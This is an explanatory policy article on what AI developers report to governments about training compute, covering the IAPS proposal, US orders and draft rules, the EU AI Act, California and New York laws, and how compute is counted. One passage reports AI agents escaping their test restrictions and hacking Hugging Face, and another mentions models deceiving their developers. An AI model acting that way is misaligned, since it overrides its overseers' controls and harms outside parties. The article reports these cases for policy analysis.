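# What AI developers would report to governments about training compute: amount, training time, chips, networking, location and provider

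## The proposed list and the office that would read the reports

Training an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of calculation, often on thousands of specialised chips that run together for weeks or months. The developer knows how much calculation it did, on which machines and where. Governments mostly do not, and several proposals and laws would have developers tell them. The fullest short list of what to tell comes from a 2024 proposal by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, for the early disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities to the US government. In an appendix on what a report should contain, the IAPS researchers ask for these details of the computing:

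- the amount of compute
- the training time
- the quantity and variety of chips
- the networking of the computing infrastructure
- the location and provider of the compute

For example, a developer might report that it trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations over 90 days, on 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips sharing one high-speed network, in an Iowa data centre that a cloud company owns.

"Compute" is short for computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts it as one of the three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. During training, a model processes a large amount of data and adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. This takes arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition of numbers with fractional parts, and each step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training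 compute is the total number of these operations during training. It grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the model goes over that data.

FLOP/s, with the slash, is the number of operations a machine performs each second. A machine that runs at 10^18 FLOP/s for a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, performs 10^24 FLOP. The same machine would need a little over three years to reach 10^26 FLOP. A hundred such machines, if they could share the work perfectly, would get there in eleven and a half days. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposes requiring developers to report to the government above 10^26 FLOP. The memo puts the IAPS proposal to Congress in short form, and all three authors worked on the longer version.

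Sastry and colleagues define AI chips as high-end data-centre chips designed for AI work. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first designed to draw images on screens. A single chip would take too long to train a leading model, so developers connect many of them in a cluster, a set of chips on a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run. Clusters usually sit in a single large data centre, because communication between distant chips wastes time.

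Sastry and colleagues also explain more generally why governments take an interest in compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to count, whereas chips are physical objects, a large cluster is difficult to hide, and the work it does can be quantified.

### From the developer to the agency that responds

The compute list is a small part of the IAPS scheme, which is modelled on cybersecurity practice. Researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the people who can fix it before telling the public. The IAPS researchers want the same order for dual-use capabilities, meaning model abilities that could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also be useful for defence. The standard example is the ability to find unknown flaws in a power grid's software, which could help both attackers and the people repairing it.

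The proposal divides the work among three roles. Finders discover dangerous capabilities. Most would be AI developers, but outside evaluators, government testers and independent researchers also count. A coordinating office receives the finders' reports, sorts them by urgency and decides which agency should act on each. Defenders then respond to the danger. They are primarily government agencies, but also include AI companies, the firms that own the chips, and companies that synthesise DNA to order.

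In one of the proposal's two invented scenarios, an AI company tests a model partway through training and finds a leap in its ability to detect and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure without human help. The company reports this to the coordinating office, which passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that leads on cyber threats. CISA independently checks the company's test results, finds them alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model. Over the following months, federal agencies and the company use the model to find and repair weaknesses in several infrastructure sectors. A year later, a hostile state builds a similarly capable model and attacks, but the attack has little effect.

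In the scenario the office has an easy choice of agency. For the general case the IAPS researchers suggest a standing working group for each kind of danger, with these tentative leads:

| Kind of capability | Tentative lead |
| --- | --- |
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Cyber-offence | CISA |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
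| Deception, persuasion and political manipulation | CISA |
| Model autonomy and loss of control | A team inside the coordinating office |

The last row is included because no existing agency is responsible for models that act on their own. Threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would be escalated to the President and the National Security Council. For lesser threats, the researchers want an agreed scale of urgency like the one CISA already applies to software flaws, with grades such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act".

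Most of this sorting depends on what the model can do. If the developer's tests show that the model can help with pathogens, the report goes to the health department, whatever chips the developer used. In the cyber scenario, nobody looks at a compute figure.

### Fifteen people and eight million dollars

Kraprayoon and colleagues budget $8 million for a small office with 15 full-time staff. The staff would cost $400,000 each, or $6 million a year, and the rest would go to technology ($1.5 million), outreach ($300,000) and training ($200,000). They adapted these figures from the budget of CISA's team for managing software vulnerabilities. They would put the office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arm of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, because it knows the chip business and was already receiving reports from developers under a 2023 executive order by President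 Biden. The longer proposal treats the bureau as one of four candidates.

For that money the office would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, most of them at first from the 5 to 10 companies that build the most advanced models. The IAPS researchers assume that each company tests its models about once a quarter for several capabilities. Ten companies testing for five capabilities each quarter would send 200 reports a year, so the rest of the upper estimate would presumably come from whistleblowers and members of the public, whose reports the researchers expect to be more numerous and less reliable. Each member of staff would have about seven reports a year at the low end of the range and 67 at the high end. The office would have good reason to want short forms if it received 1,000 reports, because each member of staff would have more than one a week and would sometimes need to judge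 whether the sender had interpreted a biological or cyber test result correctly.

The closest thing Washington now has to such an office is an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which has a narrower job. President Trump ordered the Treasury to form it with other agencies in June 2026, in an order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). AI developers and operators of essential services take part voluntarily, to share the software flaws that AI systems find and to avoid duplicating each other's work. The White House announced the group in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The order also provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other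 trusted partners. Officials finalised the framework in August, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The order does not require a description of the computing. A classified test of a model's cyber abilities determines whether the order covers the model, whereas the 2024 memo would have used the amount of training compute.

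### What else goes in, and what stays out

In the IAPS scheme, the compute report would be one part of a longer form. The developer would also give its name and address, an identifier for the model, and a mark showing how sensitive the information is. Most of the form would be a full account of the tests for dual-use capabilities, including the results and who ran them, followed by the safeguards in place and the plans for responding to an incident. The researchers want penalties for false or missing reports, and a way to check that reports are accurate and complete.

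They would keep four things off the form: the model's architecture (the design of the network, such as its number of layers), the datasets, the training techniques, and the techniques for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a finished model to particular uses. They argue that these details are commercially sensitive and that someone who wanted to build a competing system might try to steal them. They also recommend that agencies not gather insights into how a developer achieved a given capability, partly to protect trade secrets.

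This conflicts with one of the two sources for the proposed list. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send governments a description of current and upcoming training runs that covers architecture, compute, data, training objectives and training techniques. One of its authors worked at IAPS. The paper compares AI regulators to aviation authorities, who may inspect new aircraft technology in detail, and argues that officials who lack comparable information cannot assess for themselves how risky a system is.

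Kolt and colleagues recognize the commercial danger and address it by restricting who reads what. Governments would get the details of development, while other developers would get only the information about risks, harms and safeguards. The version of a safety incident report that other developers see, for example, would leave out the model's architecture, training methods, data and compute. Kolt and colleagues therefore treat compute as sensitive, like architecture, whereas the IAPS researchers would include compute in the reports and exclude architecture.

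The difference is partly due to the recipients' roles. Kolt and colleagues have in mind officials who design standards and regulations and need to understand the technology to do so. The IAPS office mainly passes reports on, and its designers say it should collect only the minimum it needs for triage. By that standard, they are probably right to leave out architecture, since knowing the number of layers in a model would rarely help anyone decide whether to send a report to CISA or the health department. But the standard also applies to the compute items, and it is not obvious that knowing how the chips are networked would help either.

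### Where the list came from

The other source is British. In 2023 Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested that leading AI labs voluntarily send "training run reports" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, ideally starting at least a month before training began. Their compute items are almost word for word the ones that IAPS later adopted. The differences are small: they offer the Nvidia A100 as an example of a chip, they specify the physical location, and they give GPU-hours as an example of training time. (GPU-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs, so the imaginary 90-day run above would come to about 130 million of them.)

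Mulani and Whittlestone's reasons are for reporting compute information as a whole. They say it would help officials forecast what future models can do, follow technical trends such as compute efficiency, assess the effect on the climate, and judge how fast policy needs to move. They add that the labs already have the information because they must budget for computing before they start, which suggests that reporting it would take little extra work.

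These reasons support some items on the list more than others, and none requires the provider's name. For forecasting and the pace of policy, officials need the amount of compute used for each successive model. To track efficiency, they also need test results, so they can see whether reaching a given level of ability is taking less compute. Location is somewhat relevant to the climate question because some electricity grids are dirtier than others, but energy use would matter more, and Mulani and Whittlestone suggest in a note that developers might report it directly.

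The purpose also changed between the two proposals. Mulani and Whittlestone wanted a policy manager and two experts to study trends and advise the rest of government. Kraprayoon and colleagues describe the first version of their system as a "fire alarm". They kept the list nearly unchanged, but an item that is useful to a forecasting unit is not necessarily useful to an alarm system.

The IAPS researchers used desk research to find gaps in the existing arrangements, then took their first ideas for the alarm system to 66 experts from governments, AI companies, think tanks, testing organisations and universities. Seven joined an opening workshop, and the researchers interviewed most of the rest individually. The experts' criticism changed the recommendations substantially. This consultation is decent evidence that the roles and reporting routes make sense to people who would have to operate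 them, but much weaker evidence for the compute list. The expert views that the researchers single out concern vague definitions of dangerous capabilities and the eventual need for continuous monitoring, and the researchers call the contents of the form tentative and in need of testing.

The researchers don't argue for the compute items one by one, so most of the reasons for a particular item have to be inferred from what the office and the defenders would need to decide, with a few hints from elsewhere in the proposal. The researchers' possible responses to a dangerous capability include ordering tests of other models "on a similar training scale", which requires knowing the amount of compute. They mention further export controls, for which the type of chip would matter. They also count compute providers among the defenders, since a provider can refuse to host a model or shut one down, and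 an official who wanted that would need to know which company to call. They give no such hints about training time or networking.

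## When a report is owed and what existing rules ask for

In the IAPS alarm system, someone tests a model, finds a dangerous ability and tells the government. Most laws instead give a developer duties to the government when it trains a model with more than a set amount of compute, even if nobody has found anything wrong with the model. Kraprayoon and colleagues combine the two approaches, so that developers above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP must report dual-use capabilities.

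### What the figures are for under each trigger

Suppose a developer tells the government in April that it will begin a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September. There is no model to test yet, so the compute report is nearly all the information an official has. The official can compare the run with the largest earlier ones. If it is several times bigger, the official can book government testers for the month when training ends and ask how the developer will protect the weights. The tests are needed to find out whether the model is good at designing pathogens, because the compute figure doesn't show that.

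Now suppose the developer has finished the model and found that it can break into the control systems of power stations. The official already knows the danger and which agency to call. The compute report helps the official estimate how soon someone else will have a similar model. A thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their theoretical speed perform about 10^24 operations in a month, and many companies and governments can get a thousand chips. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations takes two hundred times as much computing, which few could manage. If the dangerous model was trained with little compute, the power companies have much less time to repair their systems.

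The same form therefore serves two purposes that need different figures. An alert before a training run has to arrive early, and its figure can be rough because developers change their plans. Once someone has found a danger, the developer can report a measured total that includes any further training after the main run. A careless figure at that point would mislead officials about how many other developers are close to reaching the same stage.

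### The US order and the rule that Commerce never finished

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, created the first US reporting duty of this kind. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or planned to. The order defined these mainly by ability, as models that perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or that could easily be modified to do so. Since nobody can measure that ability before training, the order also set a provisional compute threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

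Companies above the threshold had to report on their training activities, on who held the model weights, and on how they protected both from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers to find flaws. None of the five compute items was on that list. Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The last two are related to the compute items, but total computing power is a speed, so it shows how much training the cluster could do and not how much anyone has done on it.

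Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security began with a one-off mandatory survey in January 2024. That September it proposed to make the reporting routine, in a draft rule that it published in the Federal Register (2024). The rule had two triggers, either of which was enough:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second, on a network faster than 300 gigabits per second

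An H100 has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training, so the second trigger corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s. At that speed, the cluster would pass 10^26 operations in under two weeks. The trigger therefore covered companies that could cross the other threshold quickly, even if they had not said they would.

The two triggers could also catch different companies. The imaginary run in Iowa, with 2 × 10^26 operations on 60,000 H100s, is well over the first threshold, so the developer would have owed a notice. The cluster reaches only about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, and the cloud company that owns it would have owed nothing. (With 8-bit numbers an H100 runs about twice as fast, which would put the same cluster over the line. The draft did not name a format.)

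Companies would have emailed a notice every quarter covering anything planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an answer. After its last large run or cluster purchase, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

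Under this timetable, a developer planning a September run would have answered the government's questions by about June, early enough for the kind of alert described above. But the questions followed the order's list of topics, which were training activities and their security, the weights, red-team results, and other matters of safety or national security. From the notice alone, the bureau would have known that a run was above 10^26, but not whether it was 1.1 × 10^26 or ten times that. The draft let the bureau ask about further topics, so it could have requested the exact amount or asked about the chips.

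The omission makes more sense given the bureau's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industries that matter to national defence. The draft argues that the government needs to know how many US companies are building such models or own the hardware to do so, and whether the models are safe and secure enough for military suppliers to use. The government can answer the first question by counting companies, but it needs test results and details of security measures to answer the second.

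When it published the draft, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. Zero was a serious possibility, since the bureau also noted that 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use". It chose that threshold based on how large it expected the leading models to become.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalised the rule. No comparable federal duty seems to have replaced it. Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary arrangements, and the main alternatives were still proposals in October 2026. They included the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and a draft that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

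### Europe asks for the most

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses what the Act calls systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The notice must include information showing that the model qualifies, which in practice means a compute figure, and the Commission has issued guidance on how to calculate it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach.

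The second use is in documentation, which is required for general-purpose models both above and below the threshold, though many open-source models are exempt. Annex XI of the Act lists what the developer must document, including the computational resources used in training, the training time, "other relevant details related to the training", and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

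That is vague, so the transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) turns it into a form. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use the form to show compliance with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets the amount of compute to at least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25, while national authorities get only the order of magnitude. For training time, the AI Office gets the number of calendar days and the number of "hardware days" for each type of chip, and national authorities get a range such as one to three months. Companies that build the model into their own products see neither entry.

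Hardware days are like GPU-hours but counted in days, so the "training time" entry also gives information about the chips. The form's examples are 90 calendar days, 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 on H100s. If those figures described one run, it would have used an average of about 6,700 chips at a time, a third of them H100s. The AI Office would therefore learn exactly which types of chip were used and roughly how many, but not the peak number running at once. The form has no entry for the network or for the data centre's location or owner.

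Developers must also describe how they measured or estimated their compute, and the AI Office and national authorities can see that description. Developers must keep old versions of the form for ten years after the model goes on the market.

However, most of this information stays in the developer's files. The developer must have the form ready when the model goes on the market, but sends the compute entries only if the AI Office asks for them, for its own work or on behalf of a national authority. Each request must give a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary. This suits an investigator who already has a reason to look at a model, but it would do little for an alarm office, which needs the information before anyone knows to ask. Only the two-week notification must be sent without a request, and the Act does not require it to mention chips or training time.

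### In the states, compute decides who is covered

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold as the old federal order. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

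After that, the law's reporting lists don't include compute. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and the restrictions on use. Large developers also include summaries of their risk assessments, and about every three months they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The state's form for a serious incident has four entries: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A company could comply without giving the state a compute figure, although it would have to calculate one to know whether the law applied to it.

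New York's RAISE Act now closely matches California's law. The original bill covered models that passed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final version adopts California's definition. Governor Hochul signed it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the law firm Morrison Foerster found that the two laws require identical transparency reports, and the incident form has the same four entries.

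New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that the statement covers the company's identity, contact details and ownership. It does not cover compute, though it could easily have done so, since it goes to a government office in advance. The law gives a new office in the department the power to make rules, so that office might be able to add a compute report.

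Illinois followed with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither of those two earlier laws requires developers to report a compute figure under any of these three headings.

The states' approach spares officials from storing sensitive numbers they have no immediate plan to use. But if a company says its model falls below the threshold, officials have little to check that claim against. This mattered less when every leading model was clearly going to exceed the threshold.

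### Leading models below the threshold

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of the company's internal training data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic colleague later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a score for each attempt guides the changes to its weights.

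Under the proposed Commerce rule, Anthropic would have owed no notice for those training runs. Under SB 53, one model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and "most" implies that there was at least one. But the law's transparency reports and definitions of a serious incident apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover any Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods would not have to. European rules still cover any of these models that took more than 10^25 operations to train.

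Forum commenters also discussed how much this weakens compute-based oversight. One of them, backslashN, thought it was bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters, because a dangerous model might soon need less compute than anyone was watching for. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities take. He guessed that Anthropic's stronger Fable 5.0 model had needed about 3 × 10^26 operations, and that methods developed since then would cut the requirement for a similar model to a third, or about 10^26. These are an outsider's guesses, but even if they are right, any further improvement would take such a model below the threshold.

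Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that a figure such as 10^26 operations is only a first filter, not the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Regulators use it to identify a few companies to question more closely, then judge from the answers whether there is cause for concern. The Commerce draft worked this way, with a brief notice followed by questions, and so does the European presumption, which a developer can contest.

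Compute suits that job because developers have to plan their computing before a run starts, so they know in advance whether they will be covered, whereas capabilities appear only after training has begun, sometimes long after. Outsiders can also estimate compute roughly from the chips and the time. SB 53 has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions each year, with a preference for tests that are simple, give an early result and can be verified by someone other than the developer.

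This only partly answers Kaplan's figures, though. Closer questions can clear a harmless model that the filter caught by mistake, but nobody asks them about a dangerous model that the filter missed. The argument supports having a compute threshold, but it doesn't settle whether 10^26 is the right one or whether it should be the only trigger.

#### A lower threshold

Anthropic's draft federal bill would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, like the EU. David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. A cost estimate supports his objection. H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed take about 7 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about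 $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford, and newer chips lower the cost further.

His objection is stronger against a bill that imposes many duties than against a requirement to file a short report. Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, the same problem returns about two years after a tenfold cut in the threshold.

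#### A spending test

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined compute and spending thresholds. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud prices when training began. Because a model had to meet both conditions, the spending test could only reduce the number of models covered. It would have protected companies as computing became cheaper and the compute threshold cost less to reach, and it would have exempted all of Anthropic's smaller models.

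Replacing the compute threshold with a spending threshold for a single run would not help much either, because a method that halves a run's compute also roughly halves its cost. Efficiency gains would have less effect on a test of the whole company's computing spending, because a developer that finds a more efficient method usually puts the savings into more experiments and models. SB 53's revenue test covers the whole company, but it applies only to companies that have already crossed 10^26 operations, and a startup with billions from investors and no sales would fall below it.

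#### A capability test

The most direct answer is to require a report when a model has a dangerous capability, however much compute its training used. This catches efficient models, but the report comes late, and a developer that doesn't test for a capability has nothing to report. The rules would therefore also have to require testing and specify who must do it.

Wording a reporting rule is also difficult, as California found in 2026. During testing, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The state said that SB 53 did not require companies to report such an episode (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law recognises four kinds of serious incident. Two require death or bodily injury, a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, and the fourth requires a model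 to deceive its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In December legislators introduced AB 1, which would build on SB 53, and SB 27, which would limit the share of compute that goes to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026, *RTFB*) endorsed both.

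Kaplan's post is mainly about another possible yardstick, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that companies base common limits on it. Loss has one advantage over compute as a trigger, because it improves when a developer uses a more efficient method. But Kaplan points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out whatever a model gains at that stage. Developers also learn the loss only as training proceeds, so it could not support a notice six months ahead.

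Two duties, limited to companies that spend heavily on computing overall, would together deal best with Kaplan's figures. The companies would give advance notice above a compute threshold nearer 10^25, and they would test their models and report a dangerous capability in any of them, however little compute it took. The spending condition answers most of Sacks's objection, and the testing duty would keep working after the threshold has gone out of date. No rule based on size will catch in advance a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply, so the office would have to rely on outside researchers and whistleblowers for those cases.

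### The five items, rule by rule

The trigger determines who reports and when, but not what they report. The existing rules cover much less than the IAPS list. Only the EU has developers record the amount of compute and the training time for a model. Only the 2023 order required a location. Its reports also identified the cluster's owner, because the owner had to file them. None of the rules requires a description of the network, although the Commerce draft used network speed to define a cluster.

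| Rule | Amount of compute | Training time | Chips | Networking | Location and provider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAPS proposal (2024) | Yes | Yes | Quantity and variety | Yes | Both |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | No figure for a run | No | Only a cluster's total computing power | No | Location of large clusters; their owners file |
| Commerce draft rule (2024, never finalised) | Only that a run exceeds 10^26 | Not a listed topic | Not a listed topic | Only to define a cluster | Not a listed topic |
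| EU AI Act, with the code's form | Yes, to two significant figures | Yes, in calendar days | Days of use for each type of chip | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Only to decide who is covered | No | No | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Only to decide who is covered | No | No | No | No |
| US order of June 2026 (voluntary) | No | No | No | No | No |

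## The amount of compute

A developer calculates its training compute from either the hardware it used or the model's design, and both methods give approximations. It also has to decide which work counts as training, since a finished model may depend on practice runs, machine-written data and other models. Depending on what they include, two honest developers can report totals for the same project that differ by a factor of three.

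### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's theoretical maximum in the number format that the run uses. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that the chips achieve in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier step to finish. Training a language model usually achieves between 20% and 60%, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

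The imaginary run in Iowa used 60,000 H100s for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Each chip has a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, so together they could have performed 4.7 × 10^26 operations. At 43% utilisation they performed 2 × 10^26, the figure the developer reported. An outsider who knew the chips and the dates but had to guess the utilisation would get anything from 9 × 10^25 to 2.8 × 10^26, so they could not tell whether the run had passed 10^26.

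### Counting from the model

The other method uses the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so it requires no knowledge of the chips. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers (mostly its weights), and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text.

Training on a token has two stages. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token. Each parameter multiplies one incoming number, and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to improve the prediction. For each parameter, it calculates how much a small change would have reduced the error, and it also passes the error back to the previous layer of the model. Each of these jobs takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter. The total is six:

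training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The formula is a shortcut for one common design, and it goes wrong in several situations:

- **Models that use only some of their parameters at a time.** A "mixture of experts" model sends each token through a few of its many parts. The developer should count only the active parameters, since using the full number could overstate the compute several times over.
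- **Very long texts.** Language models compare each token with the ones before it, and this work grows with the length of the text. The formula ignores it.
- **Image models that reuse parameters.** Some apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture, so the work depends on the size of the picture as well.
- **Frozen parameters.** If the developer leaves part of a model unchanged during later training, those parameters cost four operations per token and not six.

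For Llama the error from long texts was small, because most of its training texts were about 8,000 tokens long and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues calculate 4.06 × 10^25 operations with a detailed method, about 7% more than the shortcut gives. They recommend the detailed method for models that train mainly on texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

The European Commission (2025) includes the same formula in its guidelines on general-purpose models, and states in a footnote that it is safe to use when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the number of input tokens. A model with a billion parameters would pass this test even with an input of a billion tokens, so the test excludes practically nothing. It looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the Commission cites compares the input length with the width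 of the model's layers, which is usually in the thousands.

### How far the two answers differ

Suppose the Iowa model has a trillion active parameters and the developer trained it on 28 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.7 × 10^26 operations, while the estimate from the hardware is 2 × 10^26. The gap could come from work that the formula omits or from a poor measurement of utilisation.

Real gaps are often bigger. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and found that the answers differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together. (Their annex says the harmonic mean, but for a gap of 1.4 the two means differ by only about 1%.)

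The hardware and formula estimates seem to differ more widely in one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations. For the formula to give the same answer, the developer would have needed 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the examples. With 36 trillion tokens, the formula gives a third of the hardware figure. The real utilisation may have been far below 50%, or the chips may have spent much of their time on work that the formula leaves out, such as running a larger model to help train the small one.

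The methods can also agree because both rely on the same calculation. Developers often calculate utilisation by multiplying the number of tokens they process each second by the six operations per parameter, then dividing by the peak speed. Putting that percentage into the hardware formula reproduces the model-based answer. A match is therefore only reassuring if the developer measured utilisation in some other way.

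Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, includes every training technique and reveals less about the model. The method fits the IAPS form, which leaves out the architecture and datasets. But a record of chip use doesn't show what the chips were doing, so it cannot distinguish work that counts as training from other work.

### What to count

The Commission's general rule for models that may pose systemic risk is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues had proposed a narrower test, which counts a calculation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state.

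In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call for a much broader count that includes nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project. They are responding to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which recommends excluding abandoned branches of a project, among other things. They argue that narrow rules would let developers move work into exempt categories.

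#### Reinforcement learning

All three schemes count training that follows the main run. This includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Here the simple formula can leave out most of the compute, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and generation takes two operations per parameter for each token. The Commission says that if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. For each token it keeps, generation then takes 20 operations per parameter and learning takes six. A developer who applied the formula only to the training tokens would leave out more than three-quarters of the total.

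The imbalance was far greater for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself and searched through possible continuations before every move. Erben and colleagues put the search at about 5.4 × 10^13 operations per move, and learning from the move at 10^11. Their test counts the search as training compute because the search depended on the program's skill at that moment and would have been of little use for training anything else.

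#### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, including any data the developer discarded, unless the data is publicly accessible. Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute for any data that could be reused for other models. They compare such data to text written by people, which takes a developer no compute to produce, and they doubt that an auditor could tell which model wrote a given dataset. They acknowledge that their position is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

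#### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Casper and colleagues count the teacher's training, which the Commission does not. They illustrate the problem of leaving it out with the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. V3 had learned partly from DeepSeek's stronger R1 model, but the reported cost did not include R1.

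The example is more complicated than they suggest, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model. Adding R1's full compute to V3's would count that base model twice. Their worry is still sound, because a company could train a huge teacher model, keep it private, and release a capable student model with a small official compute total. EU rules may still cover the teacher, since the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product. A law without such a provision could fail to cover either model.

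#### Failed and abandoned runs

The Commission and Erben and colleagues do not count experiments whose only lasting result is what the staff learned. Casper and colleagues count them because developers often train several versions and pick the best, but concede that the boundary is unclear when research serves more than one model.

Whether the reported amount should include failed experiments and abandoned runs depends on how it will be used. If an official wants to estimate how much computing another company would need to copy the model, failed experiments are mostly irrelevant, because that company can often skip them. But if a law is meant to identify companies with large AI programmes, abandoned runs are good evidence that a company has one.

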